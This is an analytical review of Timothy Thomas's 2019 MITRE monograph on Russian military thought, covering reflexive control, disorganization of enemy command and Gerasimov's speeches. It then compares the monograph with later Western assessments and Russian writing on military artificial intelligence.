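# Timothy L. Thomas's "Russian Military Thought: Concepts and Elements" (MITRE, 2019) and what it says about artificial intelligence

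## What is the monograph, and how was it made?

*Russian Military Thought*, by Timothy L. Thomas, is a twelve-chapter monograph on how Russian officers analyse war and prepare for it. The MITRE Corporation, a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, published it in August 2019. US European Command, which commands American forces in Europe, sponsored it, though the title page carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the author's own. Thomas wrote for Western analysts who have to judge what Russian commanders might do next. He wants them to learn the terms Russian officers use among themselves and to stop describing Russia in terms Western militaries invented.

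Thomas mentions artificial intelligence in several of the twelve chapters, though none is about it. He usually mentions it alongside quantum computing, as something that will change how Russia fights and forecasts.

After West Point, Thomas became one of the US Army's specialists on the Soviet Union. He directed Soviet studies at the army's Russian Institute in Garmisch, Germany, and inspected Soviet tactical operations. According to bepress' *About Timothy Thomas*, a profile on an academic repository, he retired as a lieutenant colonel in 1993, worked for 27 years at the Foreign Military Studies Office and wrote nine books on Russian and Chinese military affairs. The office, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, is an army research unit that studies foreign forces from openly published material. *Mr. Timothy L. Thomas* (2017), a witness biography given to a House committee in March 2017, lists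 him as a senior analyst there and a member of two Russian bodies, the Academy of International Information and the Academy of Natural Sciences.

By 2019 Thomas was at MITRE, and he signed the monograph's foreword as European Command's specialist in information operations, the military use of information and deception to influence an opponent's decisions. The choice of subjects reflects that job. Four of the ten chapters between the introduction and the conclusions are about deception, jamming, cyber operations or the information environment, which is not a reliable measure of how prominent these subjects are in Russian military thinking as a whole.

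Thomas developed much of the scheme before the MITRE contract. In *Russia Military Strategy* (2015) he set out how Russians evaluate military affairs, under headings he used again in 2019. The Foreign Military Studies Office (2015) presented that book as a supplement to his earlier *Recasting the Red Star*. For *Thinking Like A Russian Officer* (2016), he went through 45 Russian articles on the changing nature of war and sorted their authors into four groups by rank and influence. He therefore understates his own earlier work when he calls the monograph the first focused study of Russian military thought since a 1981 collection, *Soviet Military Thinking*. He later wrote *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017* (2020), a paper on two Russian theorists, for the same sponsor.

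### Eleven papers in one cover

Thomas wrote the monograph in parts. Its title page lists eleven case numbers, one for each text that was separately cleared for public release. Ten are for chapters 2 to 11, one per chapter, and the last covers the foreword, introduction and conclusions.

Two of the separate papers are still available. MITRE released *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (2019) in June, two months before the monograph, and its text is nearly identical to chapter 4. *Russian Forecasts of Future War* (2019), which Thomas finished in November 2018, has the same case number as chapter 10. In the monograph, Thomas still calls chapters 4 and 6 "this article".

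Passages recur because each paper once had to stand alone. A sentence from a 1991 Soviet book, on risk-taking as the highest sign of a commander's skill, appears four times but is still only one source. Details also change between versions. In the paper on forecasts, Thomas reports that a reserve general, V. V. Kruglov, recommended new forecasts every three to six months. In chapter 12, he gives the interval as three to five months and attributes the recommendation to "some analysts". In chapter 2, he writes that Russian leaders actually make forecasts every four to six months. He gives no separate source for this, so it looks as if one man's advice became an established practice between drafts.

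The chapters still follow a sensible order. After the introduction, chapters 2 to 5 cover what Thomas calls the building blocks: the Soviet inheritance and the training of officers; military art, the theory and practice of preparing and conducting operations; reflexive control, which is feeding an opponent information so that he freely chooses what suits the sender; and asymmetric operations, in which a weaker side targets a stronger one's weak points. Chapters 6 to 8 cover the disruption of enemy command, cyber operations, and the cables, satellites and signals that carry information. Chapter 9 is about a debate among Russian officers over the definition of war, chapter 10 about their forecasts of future war, and chapter 11 about Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff. Chapter 12 gives the conclusions.

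### The case against mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is the habit of reading one's own side's concepts into an opponent's thinking. Thomas criticises three examples: "hybrid war", a mix of military, economic, diplomatic and cyber pressure; the "grey zone", hostile action kept short of open war; and "anti-access/area denial", the use of missiles and air defences to keep an enemy out of a region. He argues that analysts who sort Russian behaviour into these categories miss what Russian planners are working on.

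Thomas's longest argument is about hybrid war. Gerasimov said in 2017 that it was too early to treat the term as established, and President Putin dismissed hybrid wars as a Western fantasy the same year. Thomas finds that when Russian military authors do use the word, they nearly always mean something the West does to Russia. He puts the share at 99 percent but gives no count. He concedes that some Russian authors write of "new-type" war and put "hybrid" after it in parentheses, so the two terms may be close to synonyms.

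Thomas had himself noted a bigger difficulty three years earlier, in *Thinking Like A Russian Officer*. Soviet authors used to describe their own methods while claiming to describe a foreign army's. Thomas asked whether Russian writers on new-type war were doing the same, left the question open, and added that most of what they attributed to the West was also available to Russia. If the old habit persists, Russian officers' insistence that hybrid war is a Western practice shows how they talk but is poor evidence about what Russia does.

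A narrower version of the thesis is more convincing. Thomas says in chapter 12 that Western accounts of hybrid war seldom deal with reflexive control, military art, or disorganization, which means disrupting an opponent's command and control until his forces cannot do their tasks effectively. An analyst who accepts that Russia mixes military and nonmilitary pressure can still want to know about these three subjects.

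Chapter 6 illustrates this best. Western maps of Russian area denial tend to show arcs for the range of each missile; Thomas cites one that *The Economist* printed in January 2018. He reports that Russia's *Military Encyclopedia* has no term equivalent to area denial. Russian officers write instead about disorganization, by jamming and cyber attack as well as by strikes. In late 2018 Norway and Finland complained of interference with satellite navigation during a NATO exercise, and Norway blamed Russia. A map of missile ranges would not lead anyone to expect such interference. Yet Thomas grants that Western planners watch the missiles "for good reason" and expects Russia to use missiles and disorganization together. He also keeps the Western term in the chapter's title, though he has told the reader that it is misleading. In this case the Russian vocabulary adds to the Western picture rather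 than replacing it.

RAND, the American research institute, also describes a gap between Russian and Western views of the same forces. It says Western assessments focus on Russia's military advantages near its western border, while Russian strategy has to make up for perceived weakness overall. Thomas similarly writes in chapter 5 that Russia has regarded itself as weaker than the United States since the Soviet collapse.

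In the second half of chapter 12, Thomas asks whether the Kremlin's civilian leaders think like the officers. He compares findings from his own chapters with passages on the Kremlin, most of them from *Moscow Rules*, a 2019 book by the British author Keir Giles. Officers stress the initial period of war, when early preparation may decide the outcome, and Putin has said he learned on the streets of Leningrad to hit first if a fight is unavoidable. Gerasimov accuses the Pentagon of using a "fifth column", and Putin has warned of one at home. Both military and civilian leaders denied that Russian forces were in eastern Ukraine or had shot down the Malaysian airliner MH17, despite evidence Thomas considers overwhelming.

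Thomas claims only "some evidence" of similar thought, and that is about right, because he looked for matches, lists no mismatches, and includes one shaky pair. The Soviet book on risk called for reasonable caution and a profound knowledge of the battle. According to the account Thomas cites, Putin weighed the situation in Kiev carefully but described the seizure of Crimea as a spontaneous decision and a poorly planned operation, so his risk-taking only half fits the book's advice. The parallels also don't show whether the Kremlin and the General Staff work closely together or both draw on one national tradition, two explanations Thomas raises at the start of the chapter.

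### Where the evidence comes from

Almost all of the evidence is public Russian writing. The main source is *Military Thought*, a professional journal that turned 100 in 2018 and whose stated tasks include defining the nature of future war and supporting weapons development. Thomas also uses the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science* and the *Army Journal*, and supplements these journals with the Defence Ministry's newspaper *Red Star*, news agencies, and dailies such as *Izvestiya*.

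Thomas gives Gerasimov his own chapter because of his office. Gerasimov became chief of the General Staff and first deputy defence minister in November 2012. The General Staff plans the country's defence and commands the armed forces, so its chief can tell officers and scholars what to study. He did so in a speech every February or March at the Academy of Military Science, whose president was then General Makhmut Gareyev. Thomas summarises all seven speeches from 2013 to 2019.

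Harold Orenstein, a translator in Leavenworth, put the first six and many of the journal articles into English, and Thomas says that many key details would be missing without him. Thomas also points out that a Russian word for deterrence can be translated as "containment", so a Russian complaint about Western containment may be about deterrence.

A journal article is often one officer's proposal, which the military may never have adopted. In 2015 V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin called for a special force for reflexive control with its own staff and equipment, but nothing in chapter 4 indicates that the army ever created one. Chapter 6 has slightly stronger evidence that a proposal was adopted. A general proposed a subgroup for disorganizing enemy command in June 2017, and by the end of the year specialists in electronic warfare were naming a "disorganization plan" among their main planning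 documents. Thomas says he does not know whether the subgroup wrote the plan, but he considers it plausible given the timing.

Gerasimov's speeches carry more authority, but they too are largely requests. He asked for a complete theory of asymmetric operations in 2013 and again in 2014, which suggests that he had not yet received one. His 2019 speech repeated familiar calls for robotics and drones, and Thomas remarks that the scientists and theorists seemed not to be getting the message. Thomas trusts Gerasimov much less on matters of fact. He warns readers of chapter 11 that Gerasimov's accusations against the West leave out what Russia did first, and he treats Gerasimov's statement that Russia was no party to the war in Ukraine as plainly false. Using him as a guide to doctrine is still defensible, since officers have to act on what he tells them to study, but it requires judging which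 of his public statements to believe.

Press reports are the monograph's weakest material. In chapter 3 Thomas lists 32 weapons and tactics from 2016 to 2019, including a microwave weapon said to shut down electronics within 3.5 kilometres, an "invisibility cloak" of ferrite fabric and a laboratory for breathing liquid. He warns that many are "in the experimental stage" and repeatedly uses the word "purportedly". But he then counts the entries by type and infers from the totals where Russian capability is centred. A count of news items measures what manufacturers and the ministry wanted to publicise. Some of the weapons and tactics may work, but readers cannot tell which from the list.

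A text may also have been published to mislead. In chapter 4 Thomas cites Major-General A. F. Klimenko, who wrote in *Military Thought* in 1997 that Russia's published military doctrine has reflexive control of the other side built into it. Thomas comments that very few American analysts have ever considered this. He does not ask whether the same is true of the journals he relies on, though the concern plainly applies to them, including the one that published Klimenko's article. He also reports a suspicion that *Military Thought* has a classified edition, in which case foreigners are reading only what the authorities are willing to let them see.

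The best reason to doubt that the concepts are a deception is that the vocabulary has lasted so long. Thomas finds the same terms in Soviet books of 1975, 1980 and 1991 and in journals from early 2019, and Russian academies train officers in them. A deception kept up for forty years in the army's own teaching would have misled mainly the army. This argument supports only the concepts, not claims that a particular weapon works or that a particular plan is in force, which are the claims an outsider would most like to check.

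Thomas acknowledges that the public record is limited. In the paper on forecasts, Thomas writes that Putin's part in planning "can only be surmised", and therefore keeps to what the military says openly. The debate over the definition of war ran in the journals from January 2017 through the summer, and a summary of its results was due in August, but the ministry never published one.

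## How does the monograph say Russian officers reason about war?

Thomas describes a Russian staff officer who works through a military problem in five ordered steps, which Thomas calls the "five factors". The officer studies trends in weapons and warfare, forecasts the kind of war they point to, and chooses a strategy for it. The officer then picks the forms and methods each branch of the forces will need, and finishes with an operational design, a plan for fighting along particular axes. The scheme is Thomas's own reconstruction. He introduces it with the words "for this author", promises "at least a partial understanding", and refers readers to his 2016 paper for more detail.

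### The five factors

The monograph's material on electronic warfare shows how each step leads to the next. Armies have come to depend on radio links, satellites and computers. Officers use this trend to forecast what each side will attack first, and Gerasimov said in 2018 that a state's command and control and its economy would be priority targets. They then develop a strategy by applying the forecast to a likely war in one region. Gerasimov often repeats a remark by Alexander Svechin, a Soviet theorist of the 1920s, that every war has its own logic, so officers cannot simply reuse the last war's strategy.

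Next, leaders ask theorists for forms and methods, which will differ between the artillery and the electronic warfare troops, for example. Operational design turns these into a plan for specific axes, the lines along which forces advance or defend. For electronic warfare troops, this stage includes the plan for disorganizing enemy command. If a change is large enough to affect warfare everywhere, the government may also rewrite its military doctrine. When Thomas was writing, it had last done so in 2014.

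The scheme helps a reader make sense of an otherwise baffling literature, in which officers publish article after article on the "forms and methods" of various subjects. But Thomas does not keep to one version of it. In a footnote to chapter 9, he lists the five factors as trends, forecasts, correlation of forces, forms, and methods. This list drops strategy and operational design, adds correlation of forces (a comparison of strength), and counts forms and methods as two factors instead of one. MITRE's abstract follows Thomas's first list.

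The order of the five factors is also less strict than it appears. Yuriy Lastochkin, the head of Russia's electronic warfare troops, wrote with colleagues in 2017 that capabilities have always determined methods. On that account, engineers build a better jammer and officers then work out how to use it, without waiting for a strategy that requires one. Thomas similarly writes in his introduction that technology now determines strategy. The five factors are best read as a checklist of what Russian officers write about, and are weaker evidence of the order in which a staff makes decisions.

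### Forms and methods

Thomas takes his definitions of form and method from two articles in *Military Thought*. In 2008, O. V. Korol and N. L. Romas defined a form as the organization of a combat action, meaning how commanders arrange operations, engagements and strikes to carry out a mission. In 2010, M. G. Valeyev and Romas defined a method as the specific way troops accomplish the mission. They wrote that its largest components are weapons and the principles of military art, such as surprise and deception. By these definitions, a missile strike is a form, while the missile and the decision to fire it when nobody expects it are parts of the method.

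In chapter 8 Thomas applies the concepts of forms and methods to information warfare, using a list he first gave to a House subcommittee in March 2017. The forms he lists are the broadcasters Russia Today and Sputnik, the army's "science companies" for cyber and electronic warfare, the information operations forces announced in 2017, and the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The methods are weapons (hackers, trolls, disinformation, satellites that destroy other satellites) and military art, such as exploiting the West's free press.

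Korol and Romas were defining how commanders organize an action, but Thomas lists organizations instead. A form in the 2008 sense should describe how Moscow would combine broadcasts with hacking and troop movements in one campaign, and naming the broadcaster Russia Today does not do that. Thomas is also inconsistent about the line between the two kinds of method. He puts reflexive control under weapons in chapter 8 but treats it as a use of military art in chapter 5.

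The distinction is still useful when an analyst studies an old weapon that has new users, because counting equipment alone will not reveal a change in method.

### Military art

The Defence Ministry's 1986 encyclopedic dictionary divides the field of military art into strategy, operational art and tactics. Operational art is the middle level, where commanders link battles into a campaign. Thomas cares more about a second sense of "military art", the commander's creative use of what he knows.

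General Gareyev explained this most fully in 2017. He wrote that military art begins when a commander knows enough theory to understand how events are connected but refuses to let a general plan constrain him. The commander looks for what is peculiar to the situation and finds a solution that fits it. Gareyev concluded that "the greatest enemy of military art is templating and schematism."

F. F. Gaivoronsky and M. I. Galkin, who edited the 1991 Soviet book on military thought, had already warned officers against ready-made ideas, which they called "minted coins". They wanted officers to be daring, persistent and open to intuition, and they wrote that inactivity can be the greatest risk.

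One example is the "tank carousel", a tactic that needs no new weapons. Tanks take turns at one firing position. While the first crew shoots, the second loads, and when the first pulls out, the second takes its place, so the fire never stops. Crews could do this from behind a "Syrian berm", a bank of sand or earth with gaps to shoot through.

Thomas concludes that Russia's academies, journals and leaders have pointed the country towards independent thought. His evidence is mostly calls for officers to think this way, though, and the need to keep urging them may mean that few do. A 2012 article in *Red Star* complained of "reproductive" learning, in which students memorize patterns and repeat them. Gareyev warned against templates, but in an interview the same year he said that modern operations move so fast that staffs will have to carry out scenarios and models they prepared earlier. Thomas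 takes this to be about the opening of a war, which eases the contradiction, but commanders would still have to wait until the prepared plan ran out before they could be creative.

Thomas (2020) later gave a plainer definition of military art in *Advanced Weaponry and Russian Military Art of War*, calling it the development of recommendations for using military and nonmilitary actions. To show that the art changes with the times, he pointed to the variety of unexpected ways Russian forces could now disorganize an opponent's command and control.

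### Correlation of forces and disorganization

Before an operation, a Russian staff works out the correlation of forces, a comparison of the two sides' strength in quantity and quality. Gaivoronsky and Galkin listed it with terrain and weather among the objective circumstances a commander must weigh. They also told him to calculate how the balance might change during the fighting. They noted that the stronger side can still lose if the weaker one achieves superiority in the main direction, gains surprise or fights in a way nobody expected.

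So a commander can try to change the correlation of forces without destroying much. In a 2016 *Military Thought* article on the enemy's operational reserve, the forces a commander holds back to commit later, V. I. Stuchinskii argued that if the defender blocks 40 to 60 percent of the attacker's information channels, the attacker's advantage can fall by half, for example from 6:1 to 3:1.

The attacker starts with a six-to-one advantage in strength. Afterwards he fights as if it were three to one, though he may not have lost a single tank. Stuchinskii wanted to slow the reserve's advance, so the effect probably comes from delay. When reports and orders arrive late, fewer units reach the battle in time to affect it.

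Thomas does not say where the figures came from. They could come from a model, an exercise or one officer's estimate. He does not say whether the ratio counts soldiers, guns or some weighted score of combat power, and he does not explain why blocking 40 percent of the channels and blocking 60 percent should both halve the advantage. A real attacker might have spare channels, or subordinates who know the plan well enough to carry on without contact. The defender might jam his own radios. Any of these would change the result, and a planner would need to know which of them Stuchinskii had allowed for.

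Iu. E. Donskov and two colleagues offered a different measure in August 2017. They graded disorganization by its effectiveness, on a scale with four bands:

| Effectiveness | State of the enemy's command and control |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Collapse: the enemy loses control of his troops |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Disruption: he loses control from time to time |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Impediment: he exchanges less information but keeps control |
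| Below 0.2 | Stable: his system still works |

Nothing in the monograph supports using Stuchinskii's percentages with this scale to conclude that blocking half the channels produces "disruption". Thomas does not report how Donskov's group calculated effectiveness, which could be a probability, a share of orders stopped or a share of tasks the enemy fails to complete. Without a formula, two officers watching the same exercise could score it differently.

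An article in the same journal one month later gives a better reason for caution. In it, A. N. Klyushin and two co-authors wrote that the theory of disorganization was still immature and lacked, among other things, a methodology for assessing efficiency. They also had their own four grades (sustainable, hindered, disturbed and undermined). The numbers look like drafts from an unfinished discussion, and an analyst should not treat them as thresholds that Russian staffs apply in the field.

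Donskov's group lists strikes, jamming, attacks on software, and disinformation as ways to disorganize an enemy, and considers killing the commander and his staff the surest means. Klyushin's group sorts the effects by whether they break the links between parts of the enemy's order of battle, between different arms of service, or within a single group of similar units.

A 2016 article on illegal armed groups, which drew on the wars in Chechnya, gives a small-scale example of this reasoning. If the leader is with his control group, the article advises jamming the whole zone. If he is some distance from the fighting, it advises either jamming the zone and particular points or killing him with a drone.

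An article Thomas cites in chapter 6 weakens his suggestion that the subgroup proposed in June 2017 wrote the disorganization plan. The article, from the journal's second issue of 2017, already called for scrutiny of such a plan's content. If the plan existed before the subgroup was proposed, the subgroup did not originate it.

### Reflexive control

Reflexive control supplies an enemy with information, unlike jamming, which takes it away. The Soviet author K. V. Tarakonov defined the term in 1974 as giving the enemy reasons from which he will logically infer a decision that the other side has chosen for him. V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin described the steps in 2015. Specialists study how the opposing commander makes decisions. They then prepare "information packets", which hide the real situation or simulate one that doesn't exist, and send them where he will find them. The commander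 draws his own conclusion, believes it serves him, and acts on it.

Thomas's clearest example comes from *The Red Web*, a book by the Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan. In 2012 supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny received emails promoting a rally against Putin, with a document attached that gave instructions for taking part. Opening the document ran hidden code that installed a malicious program, which overwrote the user's files and eventually crashed the computer. The victims thought they were helping their own cause when they opened it. Thomas attributes the operation to the Russian authorities.

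The case fits the definition, but so does every phishing email, including those from criminals who know nothing about Russian military theory. Thomas writes in chapter 7 that a simple phishing attempt fits the definition "perfectly". If so, the example explains the concept well but isn't evidence that anyone in Moscow was applying it.

The wider list has the same problem. Thomas finds about twenty uses of reflexive control, including nuclear deterrence, arms negotiations, and the comparison of protesters in Kiev to Nazis, which worked on Russia's own population. He asks whether Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, fell victim to it in truce talks with Putin, and suggests that it may explain the slow pace of the war in Ukraine. He advises analysts to always consider reflexive control when they examine a Russian operation.

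It is hard to think of a case that would show this broad usage of reflexive control to be wrong. If an opponent does what Russia wants, reflexive control worked. If he does something else, Russia tried and failed, or was steering him towards a goal that outsiders haven't yet spotted. Ukrainian caution counts as a sign of reflexive control, and Ukrainian boldness could count just as easily. An analyst can therefore use the concept to ask whether Russia is steering an opponent, but not to rule it out.

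A narrower version could be tested. An investigator would need evidence that Russian planners wanted a particular decision before the target made it, that they built a message around the target's way of thinking, and that the message changed the outcome. A target who had already made up his mind would be a clear counterexample. Such evidence could come from planning papers or participants' testimony, but will seldom come from public reporting.

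Thomas also blurs the line between reflexive control and plain coercion. A 2011 Defence Ministry document included "forcing a State to make decisions in the interests of their opponents" in its definition of information war, and he sees no difference between this and reflexive control. But a government that gives in to a threat knows it is giving in, whereas Tarakonov's victim thinks the decision is his own. Some Russian authors blur the line too. Two of them wrote in 2002 of forcing the enemy to accept "knowingly" a decision that harms him.

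Even so, Russian officers take the idea seriously. They have published on it in army and navy journals for decades, and an opponent who knows that will examine convenient information more carefully.

### Weak against strong, and when a war begins

In 2004, Vladimir Belous, a retired major general, gave a typical example of asymmetric operations. He argued that Russia need not match an American missile defence system if it can make its own missiles manoeuvre while their engines are still burning, add decoys, or blind the system's sensors. Each method targets a weak point and costs less than building an equivalent defence.

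Thomas fits such operations into his scheme by giving them a form and a method, like any other operation. A nonmilitary organization might be the form, for example, and a prohibited weapon part of the method. He admits that Russian authors use "asymmetric", "indirect" and "nonmilitary" almost interchangeably. One writer called the National Defence Management Centre, a command headquarters, an asymmetric answer to American networked warfare, using "asymmetric" to mean little more than "our response".

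Speed matters most in the initial period of war. Soviet theorists defined the term in the 1920s, and the army has remembered its importance since the disaster of 1941, when Germany caught the country unprepared. Sergey Chekinov and Sergey Bogdanov, two theorists who were the subject of a later paper by Thomas, wrote in 2012 that forces deployed before the war begins use this period to reach early objectives or prepare the way for the main forces. Thomas extends the idea to computer viruses that one state plants in another's power grid or command systems in peacetime, for use if war comes.

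Chekinov and Bogdanov were describing what an unnamed aggressor would do to Russia. Thomas infers, reasonably given the hacking he cites, that Russia would more likely take the initiative itself. He also imagines a cyber strike so effective that the initial period of a war lasts only seconds, but in 2015 the two Russians estimated that this period would last a month or more against a competent enemy.

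One of the central questions in the 2017 debate was whether two states are at war if one has already planted viruses in the other's systems. Gareyev and Nikolay Turko, a retired major general, divided modern war into two phases, the first fought by economic, informational and other nonmilitary means and the second by armed force. They wanted Russian law changed so that the state could declare war in response to a threat to its economy, ideology or information sphere, without waiting for an armed attack. Chekinov and Bogdanov thought it premature to redefine war and said violence was still its distinguishing mark. Gerasimov also said armed struggle was still its main feature, though he thought the boundary between war and peace was disappearing.

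Under the wider definition of war, Moscow could treat sanctions or a foreign information campaign as the first phase of a war already in progress. Articles on the subject became scarce after 2017, which Thomas took as a sign that the leadership had probably reached a decision. This is weak evidence, since the authors may have had nothing more to say, and Gerasimov was still asking for a "system of knowledge" about war in March 2019. Thomas expected the next edition of the military doctrine to show whether the definition had changed.

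## How did Western analysts use it, and how does it compare with later evidence?

Western analysts have borrowed a good deal from Thomas, but the traceable borrowings come from books and papers he published before the monograph. Three later examples draw on his account of Russian planning or theory, and none uses him as a source on artificial intelligence.

Duong (2020), *Russian Military Strategy Development from 1991 to 2019*, came closest to the monograph in time and place. Don Duong, a US Army major, wrote the thesis at the army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth between June 2019 and May 2020. MITRE published the monograph during that period, but Duong's bibliography does not list it. The thesis still contains much of the monograph's scheme. Duong took the definitions of forms and methods from an article Thomas wrote for *Military Review* in 2018 and the Russian definition of strategy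 from *Russia Military Strategy*, and read Gerasimov's 2019 speech in a translation by Orenstein and Thomas.

Duong applied the scheme to Syria, where the air force carried the military side of the campaign. On the nonmilitary side, officials ran an information campaign that contrasted Russia's formal invitation from Damascus with uninvited Western interventions. The labels fit these events neatly but reveal little that is distinctively Russian, because most modern campaigns combine bombing with publicity. They are more useful for the "humanitarian operation", a form in the Russian sense, in which troops move civilians out of a conflict zone while the fighting continues.

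### Creative officers or rigid ones?

In September 2025 the intelligence staff of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command published *Differences in Russian Military Planning Underscore Importance of “Thinking Red”* (Boyer and Battersby, 2025), which advises analysts and wargamers who have to think like Russian planners. It cites a 1998 paper by Thomas on the correlation of forces, and Thomas (2016) for the Russian belief that history yields laws planners can use to predict trends. Boyer and Battersby share Thomas's worry about mirror-imaging, and warn that it is likely when analysts use American planning steps to imitate Russian planning.

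Yet Boyer and Battersby describe Russian officers in nearly the opposite way from Thomas. In October 2020 Thomas told American commanders that Russia does not stereotype its operations, so "there will be no 'set play' against which to act." Boyer and Battersby write that Russian planning processes "minimize uncertainty and creativity". They count five people in the operations section of a Russian motorized rifle regiment, compared with 56 in an American Stryker brigade's. Units below the regiment carry out rehearsed drills and do little planning of their own. Boyer and Battersby advise American planners to exploit this rigidity by creating events the Russian system cannot handle.

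Some of the disagreement may be about rank, since a general can choose an unexpected plan and have battalions carry it out by rote. Boyer and Battersby agree with Thomas that Russians think each conflict has its own logic. But they say that planning at the operational level also puts mathematics first, so rank does not fully explain the disagreement.

For the tactical level, Boyer and Battersby rely largely on a 1993 British study and a 2001 paper on the Soviet correlation of forces. They cite old descriptions of how staffs calculated, while Thomas quotes officers urging one another to be creative. Neither provides evidence of how a Russian staff worked in Ukraine.

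Their article helps explain why a planner would care about Stuchinskii's example in the monograph, in which disorganization cut the attacker's advantage from 6:1 to 3:1. It reproduces a table of traditional Russian planning ratios, dated to the early 1990s. By that table, a force can delay an attacker six times its strength and can hold a prepared position against one three times its strength. On these ratios, the cut would let a defender stop an attack it could otherwise only slow. Stuchinskii may not have had this table in mind.

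### Were the concepts Russian to begin with?

Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, cite Thomas's work from 2016 on "new-generation" and "new-type" war and say that the Russians who developed these ideas drew heavily on Western military thought. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, says the Russian military tried to adopt deep attack and network-centric warfare (in which linked sensors and weapons share data) from the West under the label "new generation warfare", but did not properly assimilate them.

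This complicates Thomas's case against mirror-imaging. If Russian officers borrowed some of their concepts from the West, a Western reader who finds those concepts familiar is sometimes right. Thomas could answer that the officers fitted what they borrowed into their own categories. Gerasimov, for instance, said the era of "noncontact" war, fought at long range, began with NATO's operations in the former Yugoslavia, and then asked Russian theorists for forms and methods to suit it. That answer works well for disorganization and reflexive control, but less well for network-centric warfare, which a reader can reasonably begin studying through the Western literature.

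Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, supports Thomas on a related point. It questions the common claim that Russia has a fundamentally new understanding of war, and recommends Russian primary sources over buzzwords.

### What Thomas added in 2020

Thomas returned to military art in *Russian Military Art and Advanced Weaponry* (2020). He wrote the July version for the US Army Futures and Concepts Center, and MITRE published a revised version in October. Both are for American commanders preparing "multi-domain operations", which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

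The new material on disorganization is better than the monograph's. In 2017, Klyushin and two co-authors complained that the theory lacked a way to measure results. One of those co-authors, Anokhin, wrote a 2019 article with three others on adjusting an army formation's combat strength for the effects of disorganization. Thomas outlines a method of this kind from the same year, which involves calculating the enemy formation's real strength and then lowering that figure according to how effectively its command has been disrupted. He gives no formula, so an outsider still cannot repeat the calculation. He also reports that the Russian military has asked every electronic warfare brigade to write a disorganization plan, which is firmer evidence of adoption than a journal proposal.

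Thomas found twelve forms of electronic warfare in another 2019 article. In a "blockade", jammers cut an encircled force off from outside contact for a long time. A "radio curtain" floods one range of frequencies with interference. These fit the 2008 definition of a form better than the monograph's list of broadcasters and agencies does.

Thomas adds less about AI. He describes the Era Technopolis, a military research centre at Anapa on the Black Sea that had eighteen laboratories by February 2019. Its fields include robotics and pattern recognition, and its AI work is meant for reconnaissance systems and precision weapons. He also mentions "kamikaze" drones that can attack targets independently, which are under development in Russia and elsewhere.

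Thomas's most specific forecast is about Bylina, an electronic warfare system that AI would "reportedly" control by 2025. It would find and classify radars, satellites and communication systems in real time, then choose the best way to suppress each one. That deadline has passed. Puranen and Kukkola, writing in 2025, list electronic warfare among the fields where Russian scholars see great potential for AI, but do not report that Bylina or any similar system works this way. Until someone observes Bylina choosing targets, the forecast is evidence only of what Russia wanted to build.

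Thomas's own paper contains a further reason for caution. He summarises a 2019 article from *Military Thought* that recommends nine asymmetric methods against a high-technology opponent. One is to set "military-technical traps" that lure the opponent into unpromising research. Thomas does not connect this advice with the weapons announcements he cites, but a false report of an AI breakthrough would be an inexpensive way to set such a trap.

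The July version also contains a remark about human judgement by Thomas himself, not a Russian theorist. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for an American missile launch, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided that the alarm was false. Thomas writes that the minds of people like Petrov are the only safety mechanism left, at least "until robotics take over". He cut the passage from the introduction of the October version.

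### Burenok on what counts as AI

V. M. Burenok gave a fuller Russian account of military AI in *Military Thought* in April 2021. Burenok is a reserve major general who heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and once ran a Defence Ministry institute that studies which weapons to develop and buy. Fink reviewed his article for the NATO Defense College in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (2021). She treats it as an exception in a country with "breathless" media coverage of AI weapons and little serious analysis.

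Burenok complains that Russian journalists and military writers call almost any programmed device AI. He reserves the term for a computer that can make decisions under significant uncertainty, with incomplete information, in a changing situation. Such a system also learns and can improve its own software, whereas an automated system follows rules written in advance.

Burenok's test is useful for reading Thomas, who took much of his evidence on weapons from the press. Thomas's October 2020 paper describes a Russian modelling system that makes staff decisions three to five times faster. The system forecasts losses and rates of advance, distributes ammunition and compares plans on an electronic map. All of this could be automation in Burenok's sense, and nothing in Thomas's description indicates that the system learns.

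Burenok expects weapons to become intelligent before command does, because a weapon has a narrow task while a commander has to work with poor information. He also writes that "in the course of hostilities, similar situations do not repeat themselves", so no algorithm will suit every case. For now, automation can only prepare the information on which a commander decides. Burenok draws on the theory of military art to argue for keeping a human in charge, and his argument closely resembles Gareyev's objection to templates.

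He names five problems that Russia and other countries had still to solve:

- collecting and structuring political and military knowledge so that a machine can identify threats
- modelling how people reason from mixed information in combat
- letting a specialist and a machine talk in natural language, including when lives are at risk
- building control algorithms that combine reconnaissance, maps, weather and other sources
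- enabling a system to keep learning while in use

Commercial language models have since made ordinary conversation with a computer routine, which removes part of the third obstacle. Burenok's hardest case, an informal order given in mortal danger, is much more demanding. He ends by warning that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path".

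### Did Thomas report Russian writing accurately?

The best check on Thomas's account is Puranen and Kukkola's comparison of Chinese and Russian debates. The two, who teach at the Finnish National Defence University, collected Russian military articles from a database covering January 2014 to October 2024, along with foreign-policy journals, official documents and news reports. They coded the references to AI, grouped them by theme and condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the shared beliefs that underlie a country's view of war. They found seven for Russia and six for China.

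| Russian core assumption | What Russian authors expect |
|---|---|
| Command and control | AI will help commanders understand a situation and decide faster |
| Robots | Machines will pick targets and act in swarms, but autonomous combat robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop |
| Asymmetry | A small investment can cancel an opponent's expensive advantage |
| Information superiority | An early lead in knowledge and deception opens the way to control of the air |
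| Military power | AI could make weapons five to fifteen times more effective |
| Deterrence | AI could make a disarming first strike practicable |
| Sovereignty | A great power must have its own technology and control its information space |

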